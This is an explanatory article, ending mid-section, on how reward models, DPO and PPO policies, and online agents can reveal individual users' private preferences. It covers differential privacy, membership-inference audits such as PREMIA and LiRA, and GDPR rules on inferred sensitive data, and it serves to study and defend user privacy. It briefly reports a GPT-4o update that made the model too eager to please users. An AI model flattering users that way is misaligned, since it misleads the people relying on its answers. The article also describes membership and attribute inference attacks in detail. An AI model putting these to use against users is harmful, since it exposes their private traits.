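# What a trained agent reveals about its users' private preferences, and how to limit it

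## How users' preferences enter a reward model and a policy

Developers train language models and other software agents partly on people's choices, such as which of two answers someone liked better or which suggestion someone accepted. They use those choices to train a *reward model*, a function that scores behaviour by how well it fits users' preferences, and a *policy*, the rule (often a neural network) for selecting an agent's actions or a language model's words. The system then acts for the same people or for others. Someone who studies the reward model, the policy or the agent's actions may be able to infer what a particular user wants or once chose.

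An *observer* is anyone who tries to learn an individual user's private preferences from a trained agent, such as an employee with access to the model's weights, a customer with an ordinary account, or a website the agent deals with. A developer's own objectives and the theft of a model raise separate problems with separate remedies.

### One user's comparison

An invented user, Nadia, asks an assistant for a dinner menu for six. The assistant shows her menu A, which has no pork or wine, and menu B, which has both. She clicks A. Her request is the *prompt* and each menu is a *response*. The stored record of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response is a *comparison*, the usual unit of preference data. The request and the menus are harmless on their own, but the click is sensitive because it is weak evidence about her religion or her health. Twenty similar clicks would be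 much stronger evidence.

People's choices are noisy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, found that trained labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Learning methods therefore treat a choice as a matter of probability. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward r and

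P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose r(A) = 1.4 and r(B) = 0.6. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that about 69 in 100 people will pick menu A. Adding 5 to both rewards changes nothing, because only the gap enters the formula. Comparisons can therefore determine the differences between rewards for the same prompt, but not their absolute level. This doesn't protect Nadia, because the gap reflects her choice.

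Developers fit a reward model by adjusting its parameters to reduce −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons. How strongly one comparison pushes the gap between the two rewards is proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. For Nadia, that probability is 0.31. It would have been 0.88 if the model had started with a gap of −2, meaning it predicted that most people would want the wine. At that step of training, an unexpected choice changes the model more than an expected one. This is a reason to suspect that people with unusual preferences are more exposed, though thousands of later updates may strengthen or erase the effect of any single step.

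Unlike the reward model in Nadia's case, InstructGPT's learned the preferences of contractors rather than users. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers but hired about 40 contractors to judge the responses. They also removed personally identifiable information from the training prompts, but this does not hide the preference recorded in a choice between responses. Companies have since trained on users' own judgments. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had added a reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, and named the new signal as one likely contributor. A thumbs-up rates a single response instead of comparing two, but it also records what one user liked.

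### The PPO route

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the name also refers to the two-stage alignment procedure that uses it. Developers start with a language model already trained on examples of good responses and keep a frozen copy of it as the *reference model*, π_ref.

The first stage fits the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeller rank four to nine responses to a prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. When they shuffled the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it fitted its training records better than new ones. They fixed this by treating all comparisons from one prompt as a single unit of training. Overfitting matters for privacy because *membership inference*, a test of whether a given record or person's data was used in training, typically exploits this difference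 in fit.

In the second stage the policy π writes responses to a further set of prompts, which in InstructGPT numbered about 31,000 and carried no human labels. The reward model scores each response, and PPO changes the policy so as to increase

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt and y a response. The KL term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and it grows as the policy drifts from the reference model. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. Without this penalty the policy could wander into kinds of text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

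In this route, only the reward model trains on Nadia's comparison, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, give this separation as the main intuition for why a policy trained with PPO should be less vulnerable to membership inference. The scores still carry some of what the reward model learned from Nadia and everyone else, so the separation reduces the policy's dependence on her record but doesn't eliminate it.

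An experiment by Ouyang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a reward model reflects the particular people who labelled its training data. They split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. The experiment was meant to show that the models generalise to new people, and they do, but the gap of nearly three points also reflects whose choices they were trained on. This gap is between whole groups, so it doesn't measure what anyone could learn about one labeller.

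### The DPO route

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the same objective as the PPO route and used the fact that its best possible policy has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Suppose, unrealistically, that Nadia's two menus were the only possible responses and that the reference model gave each a probability of 50%. With a reward gap of 0.8, the best policy offers menu A 83% of the time when β = 0.5, but only 60% of the time when β = 2. A smaller penalty therefore makes a given preference more visible in the policy's behaviour.

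Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But the term depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and no reward model. With y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, it is

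−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Nadia's recorded choice now directly changes the policy that the developer deploys.

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is DPO's *implicit reward*. In the example with β = 0.5, it is about 0.25 for menu A and −0.55 for menu B, which recovers the gap of 0.8. An observer who knows β and can read both menus' probabilities under the policy and the reference model can compute the reward gap without a reward model. Without β, the observer still learns the gap's sign and its size relative to other gaps. A PPO policy that reached the exact optimum of its objective would allow the same calculation, because both methods target the same policy, although DPO trains on individual comparisons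 and PPO on a reward model's scores.

Feng and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that DPO tends to overfit the preference data more than PPO does. Their derivation sets the drift penalty to zero, which neither method does in practice, so the claim still needs to be tested experimentally.

An evaluator should also ask how the reference model was trained. Rafailov and colleagues used a model trained on example responses when they had one. Otherwise, they trained one on the preferred responses in the comparison data. A reference model made this second way has already been trained on the menu that Nadia chose, so a test that measures her trace by the difference between policy and reference may understate it.

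### Agents that learn while they serve

A menu is a single response to a single prompt, but an agent that manages Nadia's week acts in steps, so its formal description has more parts. The survey by Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) sets them out. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here her calendar and open requests. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as proposing a restaurant. The *environment* is everything that responds to the action and determines the next state. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happened, perhaps high if she keeps the booking and low if she cancels it. The policy maps states to actions, and the agent looks for one that collects the most reward over time.

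The agent usually does not know in advance how the environment responds, so it learns a good policy by trial and error on its users. *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (Vietri, Balle and colleagues, 2020) describes the typical protocol. Users arrive one after another. At each step the current user discloses a state, the agent responds with an action and the user returns a reward. After a fixed number of steps the next user takes over, and after the last user the agent releases its final policy. Throughout, the agent keeps running counts of how often it took each action in each state, which state followed and how much reward it earned. The next user's recommendations depend on those counts.

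Nadia's rewards can thus change what the agent does for a stranger an hour later, before anyone publishes a model. Vietri and colleagues point out that a malicious user could exploit this by feeding the agent invented states and rewards to trigger actions that depend on earlier users' data.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from observed behaviour to estimate the reward function that would explain it. Lei and colleagues class it among the privacy attacks on reinforcement learning. Several reward functions often explain the same behaviour equally well, so the result may be a range of candidates.

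### Leakage through training and leakage through service

A preference leaks *through training* when a user's data shaped a model that others can use or inspect. An observer with access to the shared reward model or policy can learn Nadia's preference without seeing the agent act for her, possibly years after her click.

A preference leaks *through service* when someone else sees the agent act on it. If Nadia's assistant asks a restaurant for a table for six with no pork and no alcohol, the restaurant learns her preferences even if no model ever trained on her data, since the assistant may have read them in her instructions.

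Personalisation can combine the two. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as a reward r(x, y, u) that depends on the user u, together with a separate policy for each user. Some systems store a small set of extra parameters for each person, while others put the person's history or stated preferences in the prompt. Extra parameters trained on Nadia alone are a concentrated record of her choices, and anyone who obtains the file doesn't have to separate her choices from other people's. Xie and colleagues also observe that one person's feedback is often too sparse to learn from, so developers pool users with similar tastes. Pooling reintroduces leakage through training, because Nadia's choices then influence what the other members of her group receive.

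Nadia needs separate protections for the shared model and the restaurant, because deleting her comparisons from a training set doesn't affect what the restaurant learns, and confidentiality on the restaurant's side doesn't affect what the model reveals. Vietri and colleagues address only the shared model. They assume that users willingly give the agent information in return for a service and want to keep it from third parties. Their guarantee, *joint differential privacy*, limits what the agent's dealings with all other users, and its final policy, reveal about a given user. It excludes the actions the agent takes for that user, who would otherwise get no useful service, so it doesn't limit what an observer can learn by watching those actions.

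### Differential privacy

Most formal protection against leakage through training rests on *differential privacy*, a limit on how much any one record can change the outcome of a computation. Let M be a randomised algorithm, for instance a training procedure with added noise, and call two datasets D and D′ *neighbouring* if they differ in one unit of data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

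P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, apply this definition to comparisons. They treat the prompt and the two responses as public and protect only the choice, which gives *label privacy*. D then contains Nadia's click on menu A, and D′ is the same except that she clicked menu B.

The number ε is the *privacy budget*, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. When δ = 0, ε limits how sure an observer can be of Nadia's choice after seeing the trained model. If the observer knows every other record and initially considers her two possible choices equally likely, the limit is e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is about 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.3% for ε = 5. An actual attack may fall well short of these limits, but a budget of 5 does not by itself rule out near-certainty.

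The term δ allows a small probability that that bound fails. It has to be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. Otherwise, the definition would admit algorithms that are clearly not private. For example, an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on the unit in which neighbouring datasets differ, which can be one choice, one whole comparison or everything a single user contributed. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists *group privacy* among the definition's basic properties. When δ = 0, a budget of ε for one record becomes kε for k records together. In InstructGPT, one labeller who ranks nine responses produces 36 comparisons, so a budget of 0.1 per comparison becomes 3.6 for that ranking. This limits the accuracy of the observer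 who must decide between two possible rankings to 97%.

Two further properties determine how a guarantee travels through a training pipeline.

- *Post-processing.* No computation on the output of a differentially private algorithm can weaken the guarantee, provided it does not go back to the raw data. If a developer fits the reward model privately and then trains a policy against it with PPO, the policy inherits the protection for the comparisons. The inheritance fails if the developer reuses the raw comparisons later, for example to choose between finished policies. Under label privacy it also never covered Nadia's prompt. DPO has no intermediate reward model to protect, so the developer must either train the policy itself privately or randomise the choices beforehand.
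- *Composition.* Budgets add up when several computations use the same data. A developer who refits a reward model on the same comparisons every month, each time with ε = 1, and releases every version has spent up to 12 by the end of the year. The values of δ add up as well. More refined accounting can often prove a smaller total, but the total still grows with each release.

The definition doesn't specify who adds the noise. In the *central* model, a trusted learner holds everyone's raw choices and randomises during training or before release, so Nadia relies on the learner's honesty and security. In the *local* model, her own device randomises her choice before sending it, for instance by randomised response, which sometimes reports the opposite of the true answer. According to OpenDP's *The Local Model*, this protects users even if someone intercepts the data or the collector is untrustworthy,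 but makes the aggregate results less accurate. Chowdhury and colleagues note that an estimator that meets the local guarantee for choices also meets the central one, because of post-processing.

With cryptography, several parties can jointly compute a differentially private result without any of them seeing the raw data. This removes the need for a trusted learner while keeping the accuracy of the central model. NIST, the US standards institute, cautions that such computation is usually several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary processing, and often too slow for large datasets.

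## Deciding what to protect and from whom

Checking a privacy claim about a trained agent requires knowing what the agent is supposed to hide. An evaluator should first write down the secret, the observer and the *unit of protection*, meaning how much of a user's data the claim covers. For Nadia, the statement might be that someone who holds the final weights and knows her prompts and all the menus should be unable to tell which menus she chose, across all her comparisons taken together. Changing any part of that statement can change which test applies, and often which defence.

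### The secret and the unit

A user may want to hide any of four things. The first is that she took part in training, which matters when the contributors are a sensitive group, such as the patients of a single clinic. The second is how she chose in a particular comparison. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as the secret and notes that preferences on politically charged prompts may expose a person's beliefs or group membership. The third is her whole reward function, which describes how she weighs everything the agent decides for her. In a negotiation, this includes the highest price she would pay. The fourth is any trait she never stated but that her preferences may imply, such as her health, politics or income. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues,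 2025) gives the example of investment advisers whose ratings of a model's recommendations may reflect their own strategies and appetite for risk.

A defence for one of these secrets can leave the others exposed. Label privacy covers only the choice, so it doesn't hide that Nadia took part. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that label privacy is insufficient when prompts are sensitive. For example, someone who asks for a menu suitable for a dialysis patient has disclosed a health condition before clicking on anything.

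The unit of protection matters because users typically contribute many comparisons, while most of the earlier work that Zhang and colleagues review protects each comparison separately. Privacy budgets add up across one person's records, so a guarantee of 0.1 per choice weakens to 2 across twenty of Nadia's choices.

Protecting each user's data separately is sometimes not enough. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) describes a mother and son who both consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. The mother's condition affects her son's, so if both join, it influences the published result through two records, and its total effect can be twice what the guarantee allows for one. The same could happen if Nadia and her husband both rate menus for their household. Differential privacy limits the effect of the data a person supplies, but others may still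 learn facts about her life through data that someone else supplies.

### Five observers

Whoever has the model's weights may be an employee, a business customer or, if the model is openly released, anyone. This observer can compute the probability of any response and inspect the network's internal values. Jiang and colleagues assume an observer who also sees intermediate training checkpoints and knows the text of every prompt and response. A guarantee that holds against this observer also holds against anyone who sees less of the same model.

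A user of an interface sends prompts and receives text, sometimes with word probabilities. Other users of a shared agent see only what it does for them, but they can feed it invented data to provoke informative actions.

The remaining two observers need no access to the model. A network operator, such as an employer or broadband provider, carries the agent's traffic. Encryption hides the traffic's content, but usually not which servers the agent contacts, when, or how much data it exchanges with them. The other party to a purchase or negotiation sees the agent's requests, offers and refusals.

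| Secret | Observers to consider first | Applicable test | What the test has to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user took part | Holder of the weights; user of the interface; other users of a shared agent | Membership inference on one comparison or on all of a user's data | Chance, on non-members drawn from the same population |
| Her choice in one comparison | Holder of the weights; user of an interface that shows probabilities | Score both possible choices and see which one the model fits better | The guess from a model trained without that comparison |
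| Her whole reward function | Holder of a personal reward model; other party to a negotiation | Reward reconstruction from scores or actions | The reward function of an average user |
| A trait her preferences imply | Network operator; other party to a purchase; user of the interface | Predict the trait from traffic, actions or outputs | A prediction from population statistics alone |

Membership inference can test whether the training data included one prompt with one response, or whether it included the whole comparison. Feng and colleagues make this distinction and note that earlier attacks on language models ignored whole comparisons. If both menus were in the training data, detecting their text does not reveal which one Nadia preferred.

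### When a correct guess is a leak

Suppose Omar has never given feedback to any assistant. Among people who send requests like his, 80% choose menu A. A reward model trained on their clicks learns this pattern, and an observer who uses it to predict what people like Omar will choose is right 80% of the time. This is *population inference*, a conclusion about one person drawn from what is generally true of similar people. It can't be a leak of Omar's training data, because he never provided any.

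*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smoker, Mr S. Anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer can infer that he has a raised risk, but the studies that established the link did not violate his privacy. The paper was a response to a working paper on the US census, which had predicted voters' ethnicity from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with the 2010 data, which the working paper treated as a sign of weak protection. Bun and colleagues replied that differential privacy is meant to preserve such statistical patterns while protecting the individual records behind them.

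Comparing models trained with and without Nadia's records separates what her own data reveals from what the observer could infer anyway. The evaluator trains one model on all the data and another on the same data minus her records, then repeats both runs with different random seeds, because training is random. The observer gets the same background information each time. If he is 80% sure of her choice after studying the models trained without her records, and 95% sure after studying the models trained with them, her own data accounts for the extra 15 percentage points. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) defines a breach as a case where the observer would reach different conclusions about a person depending on whether that person's data was used.

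Comparing the observer's beliefs before and after he sees the model takes less work, but it can mislead when the thing being protected is a trait or a choice. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) argues that this comparison counts everything learned from a release as a privacy violation, including general knowledge. An observer who knew nothing about menus might go from 50% to 80% confidence about Omar's choice just by learning how menus work in general, and the evaluator would wrongly record a leak. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) describes one way to avoid this, which is to assume that the observer already knows everyone's records except the target's. Anything more he learns must then concern the target, though few real observers know that much.

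Published attacks have often lacked a proper baseline. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared attacks that infer a sensitive trait from a model with *imputation*, which fills in the missing value from population statistics without using the model. Simply guessing the most common value beat three of the attacks in three of four settings. They then asked each method to pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic from a set of Texas hospital records:

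| Records the observer already had | Correct without the model | Correct by querying the model | Correct with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

An observer with 5,000 similar records gained almost nothing from the model, but for an observer with only 50, access to the model's weights doubled the number of correct guesses. Jayaraman and Evans attribute this success to what the model had learned about the population, and they found that differentially private training did not remove the risk.

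Jayaraman and Evans cite Graham Cormode's argument that a population inference should count as a privacy risk if the model makes guesses about individuals more accurate, whether or not they contributed data. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a neural network that predicts sexual orientation from a photograph. If its developers had trained it with differential privacy, each participant would know that taking part had made little difference to the model, but anyone with a photograph of them could still use the model against them. Refusing to take part would barely help either, unless the person persuaded many others to refuse as well.

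So deleting Nadia's comparisons, or training on them privately, addresses only the leak from her data. If the harm comes from population inference, the developer has to restrict what the model will predict, limit who may query it, or not build it.

### Reading a test result

A membership test scores each record, and the evaluator needs to know how well those scores separate members from non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) sets this up as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the observer a training record or a fresh one from the same population. The observer can query the model and draw more records from that population, and must then say which kind of record was given. General knowledge about the population doesn't help, because both kinds of record come from it.

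The most common summary of an attack's success is AUROC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. It averages over every possible threshold, which can hide serious exposure. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that always succeeds on a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random on the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both attacks have the same average accuracy, but the first completely exposes a few people, while the second is practically useless.

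Overall accuracy can also overstate how well an attack identifies members. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack on an image classifier that was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of images it most confidently labeled as members. They therefore recommend reporting the *true positive rate*, the share of members that the attack flags, at a low *false positive rate*, the share of non-members it flags by mistake. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this attack found no members. *LeakBoost* (2026) still follows this convention and treats the area under the full curve as supplementary. Measuring such low rates takes a lot of data, because with 1,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% is a single false alarm.

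Neither measure gives the probability that a flagged person took part. That *posterior probability* also depends on the *prior*, the observer's estimate before the test. For example, a test with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% might be applied to 100,000 people.

| Prior | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Posterior for a flagged person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 of 1,000 | 990 of 99,000 | about 9% |
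| 50% | 5,000 of 50,000 | 500 of 50,000 | about 91% |

A stranger who picks names from a large customer list may be in the first position. A colleague who knows that Nadia uses the assistant daily, and that half of its daily users rate its answers, is in the second. In both cases, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by ten. A negative result is only weak evidence that Nadia didn't take part, since it lowers the colleague's estimate from 50% to about 48%.

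The attacker's choice of threshold also affects what share of the flagged records had been in the training data. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) reports an attack whose threshold was first set to maximize the gap between its true and false positive rates. The gap was about 22 points, and about 59% of the flagged records had been in the training data. With a much stricter threshold, that share rose to about 93%, although the gap shrank to about one point.

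An evaluator should report the prior alongside the posterior. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) argues that the change from prior to posterior gives a data holder more information about the risk of a release than the posterior alone. A posterior of 91% is alarming if the observer started at 50%, but not if he started at 90%. For a single protected choice, Jiang and colleagues show that a privacy budget of ε lets the odds rise or fall by a factor of at most e^ε. If an observer is already 80% sure that Nadia prefers menu A, a budget of 1 keeps his final estimate between about 60% and 92%.

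### Inferred preferences in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data in Article 4(1) as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Nadia's click is personal data if the developer can link it to her, and so is a prediction that someone attaches to her name. The definition of profiling in Article 4(4) expressly includes predicting personal preferences.

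Stricter rules apply to sensitive data. Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal matters such as political opinions or religious beliefs, or that concern health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The list doesn't include menu choices, but a menu choice may imply something that is listed, such as a religious belief or a health condition.

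The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such indirect disclosure in August 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the declarant's partner. The partner's name is not inherently sensitive, but a reader could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that publishing data liable to reveal sexual orientation indirectly counts as processing sensitive data. It reasoned that excluding information revealed by deduction would undermine the stronger protection the law is meant to provide.

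The same reasoning could cover a record of menu choices that reveals someone's religion. However, a partner's name supports a much firmer deduction than one refused bottle of wine, and the judgment sets no minimum probability for such deductions. The Court found that combining published data makes the intrusion more serious because it allows a particularly detailed picture of someone's private life. It also considered how many people could access the data and how. Publishing twenty linked choices on an open website would therefore be a more serious intrusion than recording one choice in a restricted file.

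Neither Article 4(1) nor the Court's reasoning depends on whether the person contributed training data. If an observer uses a model to predict Omar's religion and records the result under his name, the entry may be sensitive personal data even though the model was not trained on his data. Whether the model itself counts as anonymous is a separate legal question.

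## Testing whether a person's comparisons were used in training

A membership test estimates whether a given model was trained on a comparison that the evaluator already holds in full. Developers run such tests to find out how much an observer could learn about who took part. Nadia could also use one to check whether a company trained on her feedback without permission. The procedure is the same in both cases, but a developer averaging over thousands of records can tolerate some false positives, while an accusation about one person's data needs a very low false positive rate. Verbatim memorisation, in which a model repeats training text word for word, is a narrower problem, and a model that never does this can still reveal membership.

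### Running the audit

An audit has four steps.

1. *Collect known members and matched non-members.* The members come from the training records. The non-members should resemble them in topic, length, date and source, and differ only in that the model never trained on them.
2. *Score every comparison under two models.* The evaluator computes the log-probability of each response under the trained model and under a reference model, usually the checkpoint from just before preference training. Subtracting the reference score removes much of the effect of a response simply being short or ordinary.
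3. *Combine the scores.* Each comparison ends up with one number, and a higher number means stronger evidence of membership.
4. *Report error rates on fresh records.* The evaluator sets any threshold on one part of the data and measures true and false positive rates on the rest. These rates can also yield a lower bound on ε.

The first step causes the most trouble. If the members are older or longer than the non-members, a test can separate them by age or length without measuring anything about the model. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, guarded against this with a *blind baseline*, a classifier that predicts membership from word frequencies and surface statistics without access to the model's internal values. They counted a membership signal as informative only if it passed two checks that are easy to run: it had to beat this baseline, and the same method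 had to fall to chance when they shuffled the membership labels.

Random sampling during training can also produce matched members and non-members. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) trains with DPO for 100 steps, too few to reach every comparison in the pool. It counts the comparisons sampled at least once as members and draws non-members from the rest. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) follows a more common design, comparing 1,000 training examples with 1,000 from a held-out test set. This works as long as both sets were collected from the same source in the same way. To test whether a person took part, the evaluator should place all of that person's comparisons in the same group. Otherwise, the model may have learned Nadia's tastes from the half of her comparisons used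 in training, which would make the other half unreliable as non-members.

Sample size limits what an audit can detect. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, a test that carries no information will produce an AUROC between about 0.475 and 0.525 in 95% of audits. With 64 of each, the range widens to about 0.40 to 0.60.

### The PREMIA scores

Feng and colleagues designed PREMIA, short for "preference data MIA", for this kind of data. For a single response y to a prompt x, its score is the ratio

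ρ(y) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x),

where π is the trained policy and π_ref the reference model. A high ratio for a preferred response suggests membership, and so does a low ratio for a rejected one. For the whole comparison, PREMIA subtracts one ratio from the other:

Δρ = ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l).

This resembles the quantity that DPO pushes up during training, but DPO uses logarithms. Its margin is β · [log ρ(y_w) − log ρ(y_l)]. For a single response, the choice makes no difference to AUROC, because taking a logarithm doesn't change which records score higher. For a whole comparison it can change the order considerably, as three invented comparisons of Nadia's show for β = 0.1:

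| Comparison | Log-ratio of preferred response | Log-ratio of rejected response | DPO margin | PREMIA's Δρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | +12 | −8 | 2.0 | about 163,000 |
| Hotel | +3 | −1 | 0.4 | about 20 |
| Gift | +2 | −18 | 2.0 | about 7 |

The menu and the gift have the same margin, yet PREMIA ranks the gift below the hotel. A rejected response's ratio can only fall from 1 towards 0, while a preferred response's ratio can grow without limit, so the difference between the raw ratios barely reflects how far training pushed the rejected response down. An evaluator auditing a DPO model should therefore also compute the logarithmic version. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* uses a logarithmic version that also averages the log-probability over the words of each response, so that long responses don't dominate.

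To interpret a margin threshold, the evaluator needs to know how many non-members exceed it. Suppose the evaluator labels every comparison with a margin above 1 a member. The menu, at 2.0, is labeled a member, and the hotel, at 0.4, is not. A margin of 1 means that the policy's implicit reward gives the recorded choice a probability of 73%, and a good model will give at least that probability to many choices it has never seen. If 40% of non-members exceed the threshold, the menu's result is almost no evidence that it was used in training.

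PREMIA requires the probabilities that the trained model assigns to both responses, and access to a reference model close to its base model. Feng and colleagues call this assumption optimistic but realistic for organisations that adapt open models, and they present their results as a practical upper bound on exposure. The reference need not match the base model exactly. When they tested a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA policy against a 3-billion-parameter reference from the same family, AUROC for whole comparisons on Stack Exchange data fell only from 0.907 to 0.882. The test cannot be run on a closed model that returns only text.

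### Exposure after DPO and after PPO

Feng and colleagues trained models ranging in size from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B on two datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO. Each Stack Exchange record pairs two answers to a programming question, and the one with more votes counts as preferred. Each IMDB record pairs two machine-written film reviews, and the more positive one counts as preferred. They trained on 80,000 Stack Exchange records and used a separate evaluation split as non-members. The AUROC for whole comparisons was as follows:

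| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.899 | 0.515 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.928 | 0.519 | 0.692 | 0.519 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 0.907 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.932 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

On Stack Exchange, the DPO models are badly exposed, while the PPO models are barely exposed. The test works better when it uses both responses. For Mistral-7B after DPO, it scores 0.932 on the pair, compared with 0.803 on the preferred response alone and 0.760 on the rejected one alone. Perplexity, an older test that measures how well the model predicts the text and uses no reference model, scores only 0.575 on the preferred response.

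The gap nearly vanishes for the larger models on IMDB. Feng and colleagues attribute this to how easy the task is. Mistral-7B learned to tell the preferred review from the rejected one with over 90% accuracy within the first fifth of a pass through the data. A model that has learned "prefer the positive review" gives large margins even to comparisons it never saw, so the comparisons used in training no longer stand out. Stack Exchange votes follow no such simple rule, and fitting individual records helps the model more. Personal taste is also hard to reduce to a rule, so it may be closer to the Stack Exchange case, although neither dataset contains one person's private choices.

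Training settings may explain some of the difference in exposure between DPO and PPO. DPO made three passes over the data at a learning rate about nine times that of PPO, and a higher rate tends to fit the training records more tightly. Feng and colleagues also report only AUROC for these tests, so a few records could be heavily exposed even where the score is 0.52. For Mistral-7B on Stack Exchange, the PPO policy earned a better average reward than the DPO policy (−0.77 against −1.04), so its lower exposure did not come with a lower reward. However, PPO trains directly on the reward model's scores, which favours it in any comparison that uses them.

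The gap is expected if only the reward model trains on Nadia's choice. A PPO policy is trained on menus it generates, and it may never generate one close to the menu she rejected, so the probability it assigns to that menu's exact wording is weak evidence about her.

This protects only the policy. An observer who obtains the reward model's weights or can query its scores could compare the rewards for her two menus instead. Feng and colleagues tested the policies and not the reward models, so their figure of 0.52 is not evidence that a developer can safely publish the reward model. The policy itself can also leak data from an earlier training stage. In their experiment, the model trained on the preferred Stack Exchange responses as ordinary text before PPO. When they used the base model from before that stage as the reference, AUROC for Mistral-7B's preferred responses was still only 0.523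 after PPO. A developer who repeats this stage more often or uses less data might see a higher AUROC.

The theoretical argument for the gap rests on strong assumptions. If a record is equally likely to be a member or not, the best possible test gives its probability of membership as

σ((τ − ℓ) / T),

averaged over the other training data the model might have seen. Here ℓ is the trained model's loss on the record, T reflects the randomness of training, and τ is a threshold that in principle differs from record to record. Feng and colleagues show that DPO's membership score is at least as high as PPO's, but besides setting β = 0 they have to assume that both methods reach the exact optimum of their objectives and that τ is the same constant for every record. Even then, "at least as high" allows for no gap at all. They call the constant threshold quite restrictive and also derive a bound that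 does without it. That bound rises when a method overfits more and when the dataset is smaller, which should worry anyone who trains on the feedback of a few hundred users.

### A separate baseline for every comparison

A constant threshold treats all comparisons as equally predictable, but any competent model can predict some choices without having trained on them, while others are hard for every model to predict without that training. Carlini and colleagues' *likelihood ratio attack* (LiRA) replaces the constant with a baseline for each record.

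*On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) describes the procedure. The attacker uses data from the same population as the target model's training data to train pairs of *shadow models*, which imitate the target's architecture and training method. One model in each pair is trained on the record in question and the other isn't. The attacker computes the record's score under every shadow model, then fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it. The evidence for membership is the ratio of the two densities at the record's score under the target model.

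Two of Nadia's comparisons show how this can reverse a verdict. Suppose the shadow models produce the following average margins, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every case:

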